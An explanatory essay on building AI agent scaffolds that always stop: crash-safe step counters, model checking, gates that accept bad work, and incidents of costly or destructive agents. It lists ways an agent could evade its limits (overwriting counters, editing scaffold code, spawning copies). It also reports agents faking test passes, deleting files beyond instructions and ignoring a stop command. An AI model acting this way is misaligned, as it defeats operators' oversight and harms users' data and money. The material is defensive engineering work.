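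A stub can't test the connection to the real model. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' loops, the scaffold withheld a setting that the agent program needed to start. The program never ran and returned nothing, so the loop reached its attempt limit and halted every time. A short test with the real model would catch this if it checked that the model had produced some output.

### Deleting each guard

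Tests can all pass without checking that the code enforces its limits. Bhardwaj and colleagues ask, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" A developer can answer this by deleting one guard (a line that enforces a limit) at a time and rerunning the tests. If every test still passes, the tests wouldn't catch a later change that removed that guard by accident.

The researchers did not check whether their code enforced its limits until they had finished their proofs. They then found six bounds that they had declared but not enforced. Their program had checked the limit on elapsed time only between attempts, so they added code that cuts an attempt off when time runs out, and tests for that code. Without the cutoff, a run with a two-second limit took 60.1 seconds.

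Bhardwaj and colleagues' no-progress window could not take effect with any worker that ran as a separate program. The scaffold was supposed to compare the files after each attempt with the files before that attempt, but it compared them with a copy made when it set up the loop. Once a worker had changed one file, every later attempt seemed to have changed something too. A worker that stalled after that would have used every attempt up to the maximum. Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the program's six separate copies of this comparison with a single function.

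A test can also enforce a mistake. The proof requires the time reserved for a handoff note to be less than half of the time limit, but the program allowed exactly half. The test expected 30 seconds for a 60-second limit because its author had taken the figure from the code. A referee found the mistake by checking the inequality for successive time limits, and it failed for 90 of the first 180.

Three guards in the repair scheduler support the termination proof, but only one had a test at first. One of the other two is a line that reads the number of repairs from the permanent record. As described earlier, deleting that line left the test running without end, which someone could easily have mistaken for a slow machine. Each run with a deleted guard therefore needs its own deadline, and the report should list any run that reaches its deadline separately from passes and failures.

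For a later release, they undid twelve repairs one at a time. Tests caught the change in eleven cases. The remaining repair had changed two places in the code, and no test covered the second.

### Restarting the process

To check whether the step count survives a crash, a tester can use a stub that keeps its own count outside the scaffold, for example in a separate process. With a limit of 20 calls, the tester kills the scaffold after the 12th call and restarts it. The stub receives 20 calls in total if the scaffold's count survives and 32 if it resets. If the count resets and other software restarts the scaffold after each crash, the run may never reach its limit.

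The scaffold also has to save the count at the right moment:

```
steps = load_count()
while steps < max_steps:
    steps = steps + 1
    save_count(steps)
    output = call_model(messages)
    ...
```

If the scaffold saves the step count at the start of each step, a crash can waste a step but can't add one. If it saved the count at the end instead, a tool could use so much memory that the whole scaffold crashed before saving. After the restart, the count would be the same as before, and the model might request the same tool again, so each crash would allow an extra step that wasn't counted.

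The tester should kill and restart the program after each line that changes or saves something, because one restart at one point isn't a thorough test. *RECEIPT* (2026) uses a formal model to check a protocol between agents and the programs they run, and covers these interruptions by letting the program exit between any two steps.

### Checking every run of a small model

Tests with stubs cover only the output sequences that somebody thought of. Model checking explores every state a system can reach (the "model" here is a simplified description of the system, not a language model). According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a state can record an agent's memory, tool calls and progress on the task, and the checker can treat the language model as a source of arbitrary choices.

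A few lines of code are enough to check a step budget. The loop is always in one of three phases: calling the model, running a tool or finished. The cap is three steps, and the model can output a tool call, malformed text or a final answer. A state consists of the phase and the number of steps used.

```
CAP = 3

def next_states(state):
    phase, used = state
    if phase == "ended":
        return []
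    if phase == "tool":
        return [("call", used)]
    if used == CAP:
        return [("ended", used)]
    return [("tool", used + 1),     # tool call
            ("call", used + 1),     # malformed text
            ("ended", used + 1)]    # final answer

def longest(state, path=()):
    if state in path:
        raise Exception(("endless run", path + (state,)))
    return max((1 + longest(s, path + (state,))
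                for s in next_states(state)), default=0)

print(longest(("call", 0)))
```

The program follows every possible run and raises an error if a run revisits a state. It prints 7, the number of moves in the longest run, which consists of three model calls, three tool calls and the move to the end. The loop has ten reachable states and 15 possible runs. A cap of 20 would give 61 states but more than two million runs, so practical model checkers store the states they have explored.

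Now suppose the scaffold doesn't charge for malformed text. In the program, the line for malformed text becomes `("call", used)`. The search now raises an error and prints this endless run:

| Model call | Output | Steps used before | Steps used after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool call | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Tool call | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Malformed text | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Malformed text | 2 | 2 |

From the third call on, the state never changes, so the model can return malformed text forever while the number of steps used never exceeds three. A checker that looked only for states above the cap would find nothing wrong, so it also has to search for cycles.

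Some checks of agent systems don't cover termination. *TraceFix* (2026) uses the model checker TLC to repair the rules that multiple agents follow to coordinate. It checks, for example, that the agents can't all end up waiting for one another. It deliberately doesn't check termination, because a reviewer agent may legitimately reject work indefinitely. An exhaustive check is therefore evidence that a system terminates only if termination was one of the properties checked.

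A model check can also miss a fault if the simplified model differs from the code. A tester who doesn't know about an uncounted retry won't include it in the model, but the stub that returns malformed text would still expose it. *RECEIPT* combines both methods. The model checkers found violations of five of the seven properties when the protocol's rules were removed, and none when they were in place. The researchers then tested real processes without a language model. In 17 of these tests, they reproduced four of seven forbidden orders of events when the rule against each was removed, and the tests passed with the rule in place.

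### Keeping the counter out of the agent's reach

All these tests assume that only the scaffold changes the counter. An agent that can run shell commands with the scaffold's permissions can get around the limit by overwriting the file that holds the count, raising the maximum in a configuration file, editing the scaffold's code before the next restart, or starting a second copy of the scaffold with a fresh count. It might also do so unintentionally, for example by deleting a file called `steps.json` while tidying its folder because the file looks like a leftover.

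Bhardwaj and colleagues store the record of each run outside the folder the agent works in. Their scaffold also checks a list of protected files after every turn and ends the run if one has changed. This check detects a change only after the agent has made it, and only in listed files. It is safer to run the tools in a container, or under a separate user account, with no access to the scaffold's files.

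Their record also makes tampering easier to detect. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text does. Someone who edits an old entry would have to recalculate all the later hashes to hide the change. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can do that, so the operator should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that the hashes reveal edits, but their program wrote no hashes for four releases.

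A stub can also test this protection. Its first five outputs request commands that set the count to zero, raise the maximum, edit the scaffold's code, delete the record and start a second copy of the scaffold. The rest request ordinary tool calls. The run should still end after 20 calls, and no second run should have started.

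## What can still go wrong in a run that is sure to stop

A scaffold can pass all these tests and still run an agent that achieves nothing, or one that does serious damage before its 20th call.

### Using up the budget without doing any work

The attempt limit stopped every run of the loop whose agent program never started, and each run ended as HALT after a series of empty attempts. But Bhardwaj and colleagues use HALT to mean that the worker tried and failed, and here no worker had run.

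An operator who takes HALT literally may raise the limit from ten attempts to 100, which only adds 90 empty attempts. If the operator also uses records of the empty runs to choose limits, those runs look like stuck runs and make the task seem harder than it is.

The end state ERROR is for faults in the scaffold, but these can look exactly like faults in the work. Suppose a worker has to write a JSON file and the gate can't parse it. The worker can fix that file, so the loop should go on. But if the gate can't parse its own reference data, which the worker may not change, no further attempt can help and the run should stop. Bhardwaj and colleagues separate these cases by who owns the file. The loop's author lists the protected files before the run, and the gate may report that it can't judge the work only if the scaffold called it wrongly or a protected file is missing or unreadable. If the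 worker's file is empty or broken, the gate rejects it and the worker gets another attempt.

Twenty-four checkers in the paper's own catalogue broke this rule before it was written down. When a worker produced broken JSON, the run ended, even though the gate had identified exactly what the worker had to fix.

The rule doesn't help when the agent program never starts, because the gate then finds no work and correctly rejects the attempt. The scaffold also has to check the worker. Model services report how many tokens each call used, so an attempt that used none points to a fault in the set-up. The scaffold could end the run as ERROR after two such attempts in a row. It should still count them toward the run's limit, because otherwise the loop could retry a program that never starts without using up any of that limit.

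### Gates that accept bad work

Unlike an exhausted run, a run that ends as DONE with bad work does not alert the operator. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a survey of incidents by the security company Cyera, lists 23 in which the damage was not immediately visible. In some, agents passed off invented records as real data or faked test passes that hid broken code.

If a run ends when the model declares its goal complete, one false declaration is enough to end it with the goal unmet. DeepSeek's harness restricts who may declare a goal complete, but it doesn't check the work. Its tools reject the declaration unless it comes with input from a person or identifies the current round of work.

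A gate examines the work, but it can still be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe two defects that let a strict-looking gate accept almost anything. A vacuous gate passes when the thing it should check is missing. For example, the rule "no test fails" holds in a project with no tests, so a worker that deletes the test files passes on its first attempt. One of the researchers' own gates was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from the list of known cases. As a result, it never examined an invented case from an unknown series of law reports, and the citation passed.

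The other defect is self-attestation, in which the worker, or whatever else the gate is judging, supplies the value that the gate checks. Suppose a gate requires tests to cover 90% of the code and reads the percentage from a report that the worker wrote. The worker can write 95% whatever the real coverage is. Requiring the report to exist would fix vacuity but not self-attestation, so the gate has to measure the coverage itself.

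In 57 loops from their published catalogue, Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 vacuous gates. All of them had passed review.

### Why a perfect score misled

To find such gates, the researchers used mutation testing, an old method for judging software tests. They took work that met a requirement, altered it so that it no longer did, and checked whether the gate still accepted it. They labelled cases as bad in advance, based on the type of alteration, so nobody could relabel an awkward case afterwards. The build failed if the code that made the alterations could consult a gate. Mechanical edits can't break a requirement that concerns two documents together, so five agent models wrote further bad versions, knowing only each loop's purpose.

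The repaired gates accepted none of 209 altered cases. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, turns this into an upper limit on the rate of false acceptance at 95% confidence:

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{1.96^2}{209 + 1.96^2} \approx 1.8\%$$

Bhardwaj and colleagues then left the gates unchanged and made new kinds of alterations. This time the gates accepted 23.3% of the cases.

The formula assumes a random sample of the bad work the gates will meet, but the researchers had used these same 209 cases to find and repair faults in the gates. The zero therefore showed only that the repairs worked on the cases that had prompted them, which the paper calls "saturation, not quality".

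An earlier count looked perfect because it left out 84 of the 233 altered cases. Those cases never got a verdict because the gates wrongly reported that they couldn't judge them.

The 23.3% also applies only to these gates and these alterations, and real agents may make different mistakes. But it changes any calculation that relied on the lower figure. For example, the chance that at least one of ten bad attempts gets past the gate rises from about 18%, at the 2% error rate used earlier, to 93%. This applies only when each attempt is bad in a new way, because a deterministic gate gives the same verdict on the same file. Errors also build up across tasks. Wei bounds the chance that every output in a task graph is correct by multiplying, over all the tasks, the probability that the check does not wrongly accept. For ten tasks with independent errors, that product is about 83% at an error rate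 of 1.8% and 7% at 23.3%.

An operator can keep some altered cases that nobody uses for repairs, and write new ones once someone has acted on the results. A second judge also helps, provided the scaffold accepts work only when both agree. Let $A$ be the event that the deterministic gate accepts a bad result, and $J$ the event that a model acting as judge accepts it. Then

$$P(A \cap J) \le P(A)$$

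however poor the model is. An attacker who talks the model into approving everything gains nothing, because the gate still has to pass the work. The second judge can wrongly reject good work, which costs further attempts, but the attempt limit caps that cost.

### Damage within the limit

*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls to online services in less than an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupting live transactions. No attacker was involved. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) adds that a financial company had assigned the agent to resolve anomalies in its ledger and let it read and write the company's billing databases. A corrupted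 empty value made a formatting tool fail, and the agent kept trying to correct the record.

The calls cost about $3.33 each on average, and the agent made more than four a second. We can estimate what a cap of 100 calls would have changed:

| Harm | With a cap of 100 calls |
|---|---|
| Cloud charges of about $50,000 | About $330 at the average price |
| Load on the company's systems | Ends after about 24 seconds |
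| A wrong entry in a live database | Possible on any call, including the first |
| The corrupted record | Still corrupted |

Churchill attributes the disrupted transactions to the agent's permission to write directly to live financial systems. If so, a single call may have been enough to disrupt a transaction, and the cap would have limited the number of bad writes without preventing the first.

A step budget counts a call that reads a record the same as a call that overwrites one. The scaffold can limit them separately, for example by allowing 100 calls but no writes to live data. Churchill, whose company runs agents unattended, recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies. Churchill also wants an agent to stop and ask for help when it hits an error it can't resolve. If the model can output anything, the scaffold has to enforce this,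 for instance by ending the run when the same tool has failed three times on the same record.

An agent can do damage in very few steps. 24tv.ua's Russian-language article *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* retells a developer's account on Reddit. He had given Claude Code 11 repair jobs on programs that analyse financial data, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went well. The last one included clearing out a test folder with 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. The agent followed them and deleted 55,550 files in under two minutes, including 48,218 from the live system. The developer also lost the stored history of his code.

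This is one user's report. A step limit would probably not have helped, because any limit low enough to prevent the deletion would also have prevented the ten successful jobs. The instruction to leave the originals alone was only text in a prompt. An account with permission to read the originals but not change them would have enforced it, and a backup that the agent could not access would have made the mistake reversible. Cyera calls unrequested deletions by coding agents the clearest pattern in its incidents.

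The same article mentions Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta who connected an OpenClaw agent to her email in February 2026 after it had worked well on a test account. It began to delete and archive hundreds of messages and continued when she told it to stop. A stop command sent only as a message is another prompt, which the model may not obey, so a kill switch has to act on the scaffold.

### Costs that continue after the run

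On 9 May 2026, an account that presented itself as an AI agent asked the administrators of DN42, a volunteer-run hobby network, to register it so it could index the network. Lan Tian, a network operator, described what followed in the blog post *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. Kelly, who writes for the company Waxell, notes that outsiders can't check the original messages, so the story depends on Lan Tian's account and on what the agent's owner reported.

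Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that the agent rented five AWS servers, each with 48 virtual processors, for a job that a $5 to $10 a month server could have done. Most of the bill came from retries. When a deployment failed, the agent launched the same template again, adding servers to those already running. After about a day the owner stopped the agent, explaining that "the cost too high and much charges on card". An hour later, an email to the network's mailing list gave the bill as $6,531.30, which Cross reports AWS eventually reduced to $1,894. Cross mistakes Lan Tian for the agent's owner, so the finer details may be unreliable too.

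A step limit stops an agent from renting more servers, but it does not shut down the ones the agent already has. Suppose an agent rents five servers at $2 an hour each and reaches its limit ten steps later. The run itself may cost less than a dollar. The servers keep costing $240 a day, or $7,200 over 30 days, and a scaffold that counts only model calls does not record those charges.

Everything the agent rents should have its own limits. The agent should be able to rent servers only through a tool that caps their number and sets an expiry time for each. The tool can also use a fixed name for each deployment, so that a retry replaces the failed deployment instead of adding a second one. A program separate from the scaffold should delete whatever has expired, because the scaffold may have crashed by then.

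Other people can also add to the cost. Members of the network fed the agent misleading text and traps meant to exhaust its context, and one section of Lan Tian's post has the heading "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic". The agent stopped when its owner stopped it. Cross presents its persistence as resistance to shutdown, but the people who tried to distract it had no control over its scaffold. Before it stopped, it had also joined the network's chat channel and built a website about how the participants behaved, and a refund from AWS would not undo either action.

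### Risk that grows with the number of steps

Suppose that each step has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of a serious unauthorised action, and that the steps are independent. The probability of at least one such action in $N$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^N$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, it grows like this:

| Steps | Probability of at least one serious action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
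| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A step budget therefore limits risk as well as cost. An operator who will accept a risk of 1% can allow ten steps. Splitting the work into shorter runs doesn't lower the total risk. Each run of 100 steps has a risk of 9.5%, and ten of them together have the same 63% risk as one run of 1,000 steps.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, do the same calculation for a safeguard that works 95% of the time on a single task. After 14 tasks, the probability that it has failed at least once is more than one half. They warn that this result assumes the failures are independent. If every failure comes from the same blind spot, the safeguard may fail on all the tasks or on none, and the risk stays at 5%. Without independence, we know only that the probability of at least one serious action lies between $\varepsilon$ and $N\varepsilon$, which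 is 0.1% to 10% for 100 steps at 0.1% each. The average number of such actions is $N\varepsilon$ with or without independence, so runs of 1,000 steps at that rate have one each on average, even if a few bad runs account for all of them.

An attacker can do more harm by choosing when to act. Wu and colleagues study loops that run unattended for many rounds, picking up new work from messages or issue lists. Common safeguards check each round without regard to earlier ones, so an attacker can reword and resubmit a rejected request, or spread a harmful task over several rounds that each look harmless.

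### A count of violations that never goes down

The proposed remedy, LoopHarness, keeps its record of violations from round to round and applies fixed rules to every irreversible action, such as a bank transfer. The agent must hold a valid permission and stay within the scope of its goal, the request must come from a source entitled to make it, and the terms of the task must cover the action. An unauthorised action is visible if it breaks one of these rules and hidden if it passes them all, and no fixed rule can find a hidden one.

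Let the loop halt once the number of visible violations reaches $B$, and let $m$ be the largest number of irreversible actions the agent can take between two checks of the count. If a check lets the loop continue, the count is at most $B - 1$. The agent can then add at most $m$ before the next check, so the total never exceeds

$$B + m - 1$$

With $B = 3$ and $m = 5$, that is seven violations, whether the loop runs for 100 rounds or a million. A money budget overshoots in the same way when the scaffold checks it only between steps. A smaller $m$ reduces the overshoot, and a scaffold that applies the rules before an action runs can refuse that action.

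The count must never fall. Suppose a scaffold uses a risk score that drops by a tenth each round, and blocks risky actions while the score is 0.5 or higher. A violation raises the score to 0.8. After five rounds without a violation, the score is $0.8 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.47$, and the attacker can cause another. One violation every six rounds adds up to 167 in 1,000 rounds. Wu and colleagues prove that the attacker's wait is a constant, however long the loop runs. In LoopHarness the score may fade at first, but once a fixed rule detects a breach of the loop's own controls, it never fades again.

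For hidden violations, LoopHarness relies on an arbiter that examines each round and may consult a model. Wu and colleagues assume that it catches a hidden violation with probability at least $\delta_M$. On average, at most $1/\delta_M$ rounds with hidden violations then pass before it halts the loop, and each contains at most $m$ of them. If $U$ is the total number of unauthorised actions,

$$\mathbb{E}[U] \le B + m - 1 + \frac{m}{\delta_M}$$

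With $m = 5$, the last term is 10 if the arbiter catches half of the hidden violations, and 500 if it catches one in 100. This term limits only the average, so a single run can exceed it. The assumption is also hard to check because, like the constant chance of stopping in Nasiri and colleagues' theorem, it has to hold after every history, including those an attacker prepares. Wu and colleagues describe attacks in which the text that misleads the agent also misleads the verifier, which is more likely if both use the same family of models. If an attack misleads the verifier, only the limit of $B + m - 1$ on visible violations still holds.

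The limit also assumes that the scaffold sees every irreversible action separately. An agent with a shell can delete 48,000 files with one command, so $m$ may be very large. A count that never falls also accumulates false alarms. If the rules wrongly flag 0.1% of steps, a run of 10,000 steps has ten false alarms on average, and a limit of three will halt almost every such run. This problem was small in Wu and colleagues' tests, where 96.9% of targets were completed without an attack. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% for the other defences. The researchers designed these attacks to target what persists between rounds, which most of the other defences do not track.

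A loop that counts violations still needs a step budget. A step without a violation leaves the count unchanged, so an agent that never breaks a rule could run forever.

### Whether halting makes alignment decidable

Melo and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim in the title of their paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They start from Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result: no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's outputs have a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Alignment, meaning that a system's outputs always satisfy some test of human preferences, is a property that some programs have and others lack, so the theorem applies to it. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems from operations already proved to be aligned and require that the systems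 always halt.

Even when programs are known to halt on every input, no procedure can decide in general whether one will ever print a given output. For any program $M$, we can write a program $P$ that reads a number $n$, runs $M$ for up to $n$ steps, and prints 1 if $M$ has halted by then and 0 if not. $P$ halts on every input, and it prints 1 on some input exactly when $M$ halts. A procedure that could decide whether $P$ ever prints 1 would therefore solve the halting problem.

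If the scaffold caps the number of steps and the length of every output and tool result, only finitely many runs are possible. Someone could check them all in principle, but there are far too many to check in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an output of 1,000 tokens can take $100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$ forms, and 20 such outputs can take $10^{100{,}000}$. Checking would also require a test that separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones. Programmers can write a test for whether code passes its test suite, but nobody has written one for human preferences in general.

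The advice to build from proven parts is sounder. Proving that a run stops after 20 steps doesn't require listing the possible outputs, because the scaffold counts every output the same way. Similar proofs can show that harm is limited. Suppose the only tool that can move money subtracts each payment from a $200 allowance before making it, and refuses any payment larger than what is left. By induction on the payments, no run can spend more than $200, whichever of the $10^{100{,}000}$ sequences the model produces. The proof fails if the agent has another way to pay or can change the allowance. It also doesn't cover who receives the money.
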